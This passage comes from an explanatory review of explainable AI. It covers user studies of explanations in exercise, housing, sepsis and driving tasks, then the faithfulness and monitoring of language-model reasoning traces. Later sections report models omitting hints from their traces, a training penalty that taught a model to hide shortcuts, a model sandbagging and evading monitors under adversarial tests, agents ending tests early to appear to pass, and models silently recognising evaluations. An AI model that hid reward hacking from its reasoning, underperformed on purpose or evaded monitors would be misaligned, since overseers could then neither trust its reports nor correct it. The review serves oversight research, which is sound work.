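This is like subtracting one set of reward bars from another. Positive values favour the AI's answer, negative values favour the likely human answer, and the explanation leaves out anything that comes to zero. Natalie's explanation is therefore that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility. It omits the fact that pilates is an indoor activity.

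Each participant answered five questions alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right 71.4% of the time. One group had no AI, and another saw a "unilateral" explanation, which listed all the reasons for the AI's answer. Two groups saw the AI's answer contrasted with another exercise, which was described as many people's choice. That exercise was the predicted choice for one group and a random one for the other. The last group answered first and then saw their own answer contrasted with the AI's.

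| Group | Wrong advice accepted | Later questions correct, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| Unilateral explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with predicted choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with own earlier answer | 59% | 43% |

After adjustment for how well people did at the start, later scores were significantly higher among those who had seen contrasts with the predicted choice than among those who had seen unilateral explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), or about 0.4 more correct answers out of five.

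Whether the prediction has to be good is less certain. The predicted choice outperformed a random one by 0.26 standard deviations, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was a fairly sensible option. In medicine, a random treatment could be absurd, and contrasting it with the right one would waste a doctor's time.

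Using a person's own answer as the foil did not lead to significantly more learning than using a predicted answer, even though a person's own answer should be the ideal foil. This may be because people who had already chosen the AI's answer saw a unilateral explanation, since there was nothing to contrast, while people in the predicted-choice group saw a contrast every time.

The type of explanation made little difference while people had the AI's help. They were right 58% of the time with unilateral explanations, 56% with the predicted choice and 57% with their own earlier answer, compared with 31% without AI. They would have done better by always following the AI. When the AI was wrong, people with its help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same questions.

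The contrasts therefore taught people about exercise but didn't help them catch the AI's errors. This may be partly due to the study's design, because whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted choice was wrong too, and usually worse, so people were comparing two bad options. Answering first didn't reduce over-reliance either, unlike in the experiment with meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people were especially persuaded by an explanation of why their own answer was inferior.

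People who had to answer first felt less competent and less connected to the AI than the other groups with AI. They also felt they had less choice than people who saw a contrast before deciding, even though they had made their initial decision by themselves. Since the groups reported similar mental effort, people may have disliked being corrected more than the extra work. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned.

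The comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable than those between explanations. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20%, but mention doing so only for the groups with AI, which would make those groups look better. Participants answered the final questions immediately afterwards, so the study can't show whether the learning lasted.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

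In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that a system often shouldn't recommend anything. He proposes that people choose which possibilities to consider and the system give the evidence for and against each. He calls this evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven decision support.

His example is a doctor diagnosing a patch of skin. The system narrows seven possible conditions down to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the patch's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then look at the other two conditions before making the diagnosis.

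Miller considers ordinary contrastive explanations a form of persuasion, because they only give reasons why the AI's answer is better than the alternatives. They don't help someone compare two options the AI has rejected. He makes a similar objection to cognitive forcing, which delays the recommendation but still explains only that one option. He intends his approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about, so it doesn't suit a driver who has two seconds to take the wheel.

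Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran what they believed was the first controlled comparison. They asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. For each feature x of a house, such as its age, the system calculated the weight of evidence for a price range h:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose 30% of low-priced houses are as old as this one, but only 10% of the others are (invented figures). The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1, so the house's age is evidence for a low price. A feature equally common in both groups scores 0, and one rarer among low-priced houses scores below 0.

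One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence, but not the prediction or which price range the evidence referred to. The hypothesis-driven group could see the evidence for and against all three price ranges, but no prediction.

| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for every range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
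| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score rewards people for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. The hypothesis-driven group did significantly better on it than either of the others, and took no longer. (For the groups that saw no prediction, "reliance" means only that their answers matched it.)

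However, the AI was wrong about half of the houses. When people saw evidence for every price range, they avoided about 21 more errors per 100 wrong AI predictions but missed about 7 more correct answers per 100 right ones. If these rates held, the design would lead to fewer correct answers if the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. Poor evidence also misled people. For one house, participants chose a medium price because the evidence for it was strong, but the actual price was high.

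In a later experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme connected some of the words in a set of 16. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, lists extra mental effort as a weakness of the approach.

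Benk and Miller were more interested in the kinds of mistakes people made. Suppose two drivers each judge 100 clear lanes and 100 blocked ones. The first recognizes 60 of the clear lanes and mistakes 10 blocked lanes for clear ones. The second recognizes 90 clear lanes but makes the dangerous mistake 40 times. Both are right 150 times out of 200, but the second driver needs less evidence to call a lane clear. Signal detection theory measures this threshold as

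c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of clear lanes the driver calls clear, F is the share of blocked lanes the driver calls clear, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The cautious driver's c is 0.51, and the other driver's is −0.51.

In the word task, people with recommendations had significantly lower thresholds than people without AI, but people who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. It may not have been harmful here, because people's thresholds were already very high (1.16) and lowering them could have brought them closer to neutral. Whether a shift is harmful depends on which mistake is worse, and for the driver the worse mistake is calling a blocked lane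 clear.

### Doctors and a treatment agent

Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, requires many decisions, unlike the house-price and word-puzzle tasks, which require one each. Doctors repeatedly adjust doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. A reinforcement learning agent called the AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients to recommend doses of both. The best doses for an individual patient remain unknown, so researchers have mostly measured how such advice changes doctors' decisions.

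In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients on a screen. They treated one without AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a recommendation and a feature attribution, and one with a chart that ranked five treatments by the agent's estimates and showed how often other clinicians had chosen them. The researchers chose moments when the agent's recommendations differed from common practice.

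Clinicians chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time, whichever version they saw, and 33% of the time without seeing a recommendation. They rated the feature attribution as more useful than the recommendation alone, but it didn't change what they did. The agent sorts patients into 750 states, and one problem was that the chart showed why a patient belonged to a particular state, not why the treatment suited that state. It could not show why a low level of urea in the blood would lead to fluids and not vasopressors, a contrastive question that one clinician raised.

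Half of the clinicians followed part of the advice or modified it, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressors, or by changing a dose. One preferred to start with fluids and add vasopressors within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Clinicians can compromise in this way because treatment continues, and a study that recorded only acceptance and rejection would miss it. Eleven clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds.

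A larger experiment also found that feature attributions had little effect. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe doses. Doctors who saw the AI Clinician's recommendation prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml per hour from those of doctors who saw no advice about the same patients. When doctors saw an attribution as well, the difference was 85 ml per hour. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Some said the inputs listed as important made no physiological sense.

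In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied when doctors would stop a machine from treating a patient. In a simulated ward with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse, 38 physicians prescribed doses for six patients, saw an AI recommendation for each one and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe.

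The screen showed four explanations of each recommendation:

- how much higher its action value was than those of the alternatives, in words;
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of death;
- the five most important inputs;
- the three training examples that had influenced the recommendation most.

Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 19 whose eyes were tracked looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. They did not look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart to find out what was wrong. They may have recognized the danger from the dose alone, since the unsafe doses were extreme. In a pilot reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' safety labels. An explanation might matter more for a subtle error, but the study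 had no comparison group without explanations.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used harder cases, for which five specialists had rated every treatment. The system found 100 similar moments in past patients' treatment and favoured the treatment with the lowest death rate; it was not a reinforcement learning agent. Each of 228 critical care physicians saw one of three kinds of advice and also treated one patient without advice.

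| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid, although earlier research had suggested that less prescriptive advice would leave doctors more room to reason for themselves. No kind of advice was significantly better than none, but the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077). Physicians did much better than the recommendations they received, but they also did so unaided, which makes the result less remarkable.

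When a recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to it, such as the same fluids with different vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues think disagreeing with the advice made some physicians reconsider the case, and a few said it did. Twenty-three of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. These results are a reason not to assume that people reason better without a recommendation. They don't refute Miller's proposal, though, because physicians couldn't ask for evidence about their own plans.

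Doctors also don't want help with every decision. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians thought AI information was unlikely to change decisions that guidelines already dictated. They were more open to help with choices that vary between doctors, such as how much fluid to give. Seeing what their colleagues did led many to question their first choice, and *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* suggests showing this before the risks of each plan.

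Sepsis treatment involves many steps, but none of these experiments let doctors make several decisions for the same patient and see how each turned out. The doctors therefore couldn't learn which recommendations to trust, or change course when a treatment failed.

### Before, during and after a drive

A driver who shares control with the highway agent could use a different explanation at each stage. Before the first trip, the driver watches a behaviour summary of both ordinary and unusual situations. In the clips, the car repeatedly heads for the right lane when that lane is free. No clip includes a stationary vehicle, so the driver decides to watch for those on the road.

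A self-driving car may move right when the driver expects it to slow down. A model trained on other drivers' choices might predict that most people would slow down there. The explanation could then compare moving right with slowing down, rather than with accelerating, the car's second choice.

The explanation should probably come after the car has finished changing lanes, because reading it would take the driver's attention off the road. It would also be a poor basis for deciding whether to intervene, because it would reflect any mistake in the agent's estimates. Its use is to help the driver predict what the car will do next time.

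Later, the car moves right towards a stalled vehicle and the driver has to brake. A program then replays the scene with the stalled vehicle added to the agent's input. If the agent stays in the middle lane, the driver can be told that the agent would have stayed there if it had detected the vehicle. If the agent still moves right, detection was not the only problem, and a developer should look at how it values the risk of a collision.

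Experiments have tested parts of this scheme, but mostly in other settings:

| Stage | What experiments support | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour summary before delegating | People chose the better game-playing agent (Amir and Amir) and were more inclined to take control from the worse of two driving policies (Huang and colleagues) | Whether drivers take over at the right moments on the road |
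| Contrast with the person's likely plan | People learned more about choosing exercises (Buçinca and colleagues) | Sequences of actions, time pressure and lasting benefits |
| Counterfactual after a failure | People were better at identifying why a simulated robot had failed (Singh and colleagues) | Whether people supervise the agent better afterwards |

These studies also tested each explanation separately, although one could change the need for another. A driver who has learned from the summary that the car prefers the right lane may not be surprised when it moves there, and so may not need a contrastive explanation. An experiment could test this by giving the summary to only some drivers, then counting how often drivers in each group ask why the car changed lanes and how often they take over when they should.

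## Language-model agents that explain themselves in words

The highway agent needs separate programs to turn its calculations into something a driver can read, whereas an agent built on a language model writes readable text as part of its work. It can set out a plan before it acts and answer questions about its reasons afterwards. Explanations are therefore easy to produce, but it is difficult to know how they relate to what the agent did.

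Suppose the fleet manager uses such an agent to book repairs. The agent reads fault reports, compares garages, writes emails and makes the bookings. The text it writes before choosing a garage, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is a local explanation. So is the reason it gives if the manager asks about that booking later. A summary of last month's 400 bookings is a global explanation. The manager could also ask for the arguments for and against the chosen garage, which would be a contrastive explanation. Unless the manager names another garage, the foil is only that the choice was a mistake.

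### What connects the words to the decision

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. When the agent names a garage, it is working partly from the trace it has already written, so the trace may have shaped the choice, while a reason written afterwards can't have. A summary of the trace is further removed from the choice, because a second model may write it and leave parts out. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries, not the raw traces.

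Even a raw trace is an incomplete record, because the network does a long calculation for every token and the trace shows only the token. Reward bars show the numbers an agent adds up, and a saliency map comes from a fixed calculation on the network, but a sentence in a trace need not match the calculation behind the choice. Models also learn from human writing what a good reason sounds like, so their explanations can be plausible without being valid, like those of the systems Milani and colleagues criticized.

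The booking agent might write that it chose a garage because that garage was the cheapest. Even if the price claim is true, it may not be the reason, because the agent might have chosen the garage anyway after reading an old email that called it the company's preferred partner. A manager who only wants to know whether this booking was sensible can compare the prices and ignore whether the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness matters for next month's bookings, when the preferred partner may no longer be the cheapest.

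### Influences the trace leaves out

Researchers can test for omissions by planting an influence and then looking for it in the trace:

1. Ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its trace mentions the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports on how faithful such traces are. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to an answer that researchers had hinted at, its trace acknowledged the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so some of the switches may have been chance, and the real rate of acknowledgement could be somewhat higher. The test also covers only influences that researchers think of planting.

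There is little sign that traces have become more complete since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its trace, and better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that the model breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Neither report covers the hint test, so they don't show how often current models would acknowledge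 a hint.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good grade without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

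If the 26% is the increase in shortcuts, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Shortcuts not mentioned in the written reasoning rose from 112 to about 459, while those mentioned fell from 888 to about 801. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving slightly.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's full safety report about a small training run that penalized what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change seen in the first run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

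Traces can still help to catch cheating. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 on an agent that sometimes ended its tests early so that it appeared to have passed them. A monitoring program that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the trace caught 95%. An admission in a trace is therefore worth acting on, for example if the booking agent writes that it will skip the price comparison because nobody checks. Even without such an admission, the manager should confirm that the agent compared the prices.

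### Do traces help people spot wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues tested how reasoning traces affect people who can't check the answer themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and used physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants could follow an argument about the subject but would rarely be able to solve the problem. Each judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were correct. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

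Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the full reasoning trace of the model (DeepSeek R1), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

The paper reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, these also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

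wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the trace, this is 76.0% × 42.1 / 57.9, or about 55%. The paper also prints the shares directly, and they differ slightly.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Wrong answers accepted (printed) | "False trust" | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 55% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
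| Summary of the trace | 52% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 58% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the AI is right, and that only arguments for both sides help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures only partly support this. People who saw the trace made as many correct judgments as people who saw both sides. They accepted 75% of the right answers, compared with 60% for people who saw only the answer, but whether they also accepted more of the wrong ones depends on which set of figures you use. The results for one-sided arguments fit the conclusion better, because these arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

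Whether traces look harmful depends on the measure. The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest for people who saw no explanation, which Palod and colleagues attribute to participants' limited knowledge. But false trust also falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept about 60 right and 54 wrong, so 47% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. People who saw the trace would accept 75 right and 54 wrong, which lowers the figure to 42%.

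Arguments on both sides led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in every version of the figures. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54% and 47% amounts to about seven answers and could easily be chance. Participants who saw arguments on both sides also accepted fewer right answers than those who saw the trace. If the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would judge 72% of its answers correctly with the trace and 66% with arguments on both sides. A manager might still prefer arguments on both sides if accepting a wrong answer would be very harmful.

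Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the trace 56.5% of the time, even though the trace came from the model that had produced the answer and the argument came from a different model. People seem to have judged how well the text justified the answer, which doesn't reveal how the AI reached it.

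When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may be a useful warning. The one-sided arguments gave no such warning, since people rarely found them unhelpful and were right only half the time when they did.

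### Supporting details, sources and contradictions

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people could check an answer only against the explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave some participants links to web pages as well. The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. These people looked for sources and became suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself.

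The main experiment had 308 participants. Each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta also answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The explanations were paragraphs of supporting detail from ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues claim only that these explanations give reasons to believe the answer, not that they describe how the model reached it.

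| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the two kinds of question. When participants saw only an answer, they agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong and Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

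Explanations made people agree more with answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. People who saw both accepted wrong answers almost as often as people who saw neither, so the explanations seem to have cancelled most of the sources' effect on wrong answers.

Participants couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one by reading it. When Theta gave no sources, they rated how well it justified its answer at 5.52 on a seven-point scale when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65.3% of the time without an explanation to 27.6% with one. This is worrying for supervision because a follow-up question is one of the few ways a manager can discover that an agent's reason was wrong.

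People clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so the links may have helped partly by making people more careful. They did spend longer on questions with sources. The researchers found that all the sources were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate, which isn't true of every link a language model produces.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on those with consistent explanations or none. The contradictions were not introduced deliberately and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions could have contributed to the lower reliance.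 The contradictions were also easy to notice because each was within a single paragraph. A contradiction between two steps an hour apart in an agent's trace would be much harder to find.

When the manager uses an explanation to check an answer, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to the agent's real reasons. A quotation from a garage's price list supports the booking agent's claim about the price, whatever led the agent to make it, and makes the claim easier to check, as the highlighted path did in the mazes. The agent's real reasons matter when the manager wants to predict what it will do next.

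### Reasoning written for the reader

One way to make reasoning traces easier to check is to have models write them for people. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instructs a model to divide its reasoning into steps that a reader can check one at a time. Each step contains a goal, the facts it relies on and a partial result. Readers can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on. If they find a mistake, they can write a correction there, and the model keeps the earlier steps and redoes the rest.

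Schröppel tested this on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The new format didn't make the model (Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters) less accurate, but it made answers about three times as long, averaging 1,089 tokens instead of 345. The analysis covered 80 people, who each checked four solutions, two of which were wrong.

| | Reasoning written for users | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
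| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Mistakes successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format significantly easier to use and more useful. They performed worse with it on both measures, but neither those differences nor the difference in trust was significant. The last row covers only people who noticed at least one mistake, 13 of 37 with the new format and 24 of 43 with the ordinary one. The study was too small to show that the new format harmed performance, but it gives no reason to think that the format improved it. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits.

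As with reward bars and outcome videos, people's opinions poorly predicted which explanation worked. That would be a particular problem if a company trained its models on such ratings. Schröppel changed only the instructions, but training a model to write traces that readers like would put pressure on their content, as Google's penalty did, and the model might learn to leave out whatever readers dislike, including its doubts and shortcuts.

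In all three experiments, participants judged finished answers to separate questions with known solutions, rather than supervising an agent through a long task. Schröppel does cite work by Schelhorn and colleagues (2025) on data-analysis agents, in which showing the reasoning trace improved how people worked with the AI. Supervising an agent for hours is different because its early mistakes affect everything that follows and the supervisor has to decide when to look.

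### Summaries of many runs

Long tasks produce too much text for a person to read in full. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and writes as much at each step as Schröppel's model did for a school arithmetic problem in its ordinary format. The trace for a single run would have 69,000 tokens, or roughly 50,000 words. A manager with 400 such runs to review would need a program to process the traces first.

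A language model can summarize an agent's habits, as in SySLLM, which did this for agents that looked for keys and doors. When the agent is itself a language model, its log contains its stated reasons as well as its actions. The summary can draw on those reasons, but it may repeat false ones. For example, it could report that the booking agent "usually chooses the cheapest garage because it prioritizes cost" when the agent does usually choose the cheapest garage, but not for that reason.

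Another approach is to count how often agents' behaviour is flagged. OpenAI monitors its agents' full runs, including their traces. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This compares two policies, as a fleet manager might want to do for two cars, and covers far more behaviour than five video clips could.

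The count depends on what is visible to the monitor. GPT-6 Astra is also less likely to write incriminating things in its trace, so some of the drop could reflect fewer admissions of bad behaviour rather than less of it. OpenAI's other tests point to a real improvement, but the two explanations still need separating. In Google's training run, a count of how often the agent mentioned shortcuts would have fallen sharply while shortcuts were becoming more common. Counting what the agent did, such as whether it opened the price lists, avoids this problem wherever the actions leave a record.

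Rare failures also make flags hard to use. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 runs contain a serious shortcut, and that a monitor catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the good runs. The 95% comes from the OpenAI research on agents that ended tests early, and the other three numbers are invented. The monitor would flag 19 bad runs and about 100 good ones. A reviewer would have to read all 119 to find the 19, but that is far less reading than going through all 10,000. A monitor that was given only the actions and caught 60% would find 12. A reviewer who read only a written summary might miss all 20, because a description of typical behaviour can easily leave out a habit that appears in one run out of 500.

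The findings on behaviour summaries and sources suggest a design that avoids some of these faults. The program would give counts, show both ordinary and unusual runs, and link every claim to the steps that support it. A manager who doubted that the agent compares prices could then open three bookings and check. Judging by Kim and colleagues' participants, most people won't follow most links, so the program would also need to mark claims for which it found evidence both for and against.

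### Turning internal activity into text

If a trace leaves out something that influenced a decision, that information may still be inside the network. As a language model reads and writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use. People can't read these numbers directly, so several recent methods try to translate them into words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to explain:

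1. The first copy, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h and writes a description of it, t = V(h).
2. The second copy, the reconstructor R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, ĥ = R(t).
3. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ as close to h as possible.

The reconstructor receives only the description from the other copy, so if the description omits something important about the activation, the reconstructor can only guess it. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation really means, so researchers can't check a description directly. Instead, they judge it by the quality of the reconstruction.

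A person can misread the text even when the reconstruction is good, just as they can misread a faithful saliency map. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which an odd phrase stands for something unrelated. The verbalizer could also add a plausible but false detail that barely worsens the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested.

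The method proved useful when Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test of its behaviour without saying so in its text. A trace could not have revealed this, and it matters to anyone judging the model by how it behaves in tests. Because the descriptions may be wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rightly confirmed such cases with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents tasked with finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The benchmark tested automated investigators, so it does not show whether human reviewers would benefit as much.

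Other methods answer narrower questions. *LatentQA* trains one model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using activations paired with questions and answers. A reviewer could ask about one suspicion instead of reading a general description. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers by averaging many measurements of how small changes in the activations affect what comes later. Some of those measurements are very noisy, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into groups and mostly discard the groups that give poor results. Their version more reliably recovered the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

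Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is the concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team does not yet consider tools that translate activations into text reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

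For now, the methods are mainly useful to developers, because they require access to the model's activations. A fleet manager who rents a booking agent from another company sees only its text and actions. Even with access, the manager would be reading another fluent paragraph written by a language model, and would still need to check it against what the agent did.
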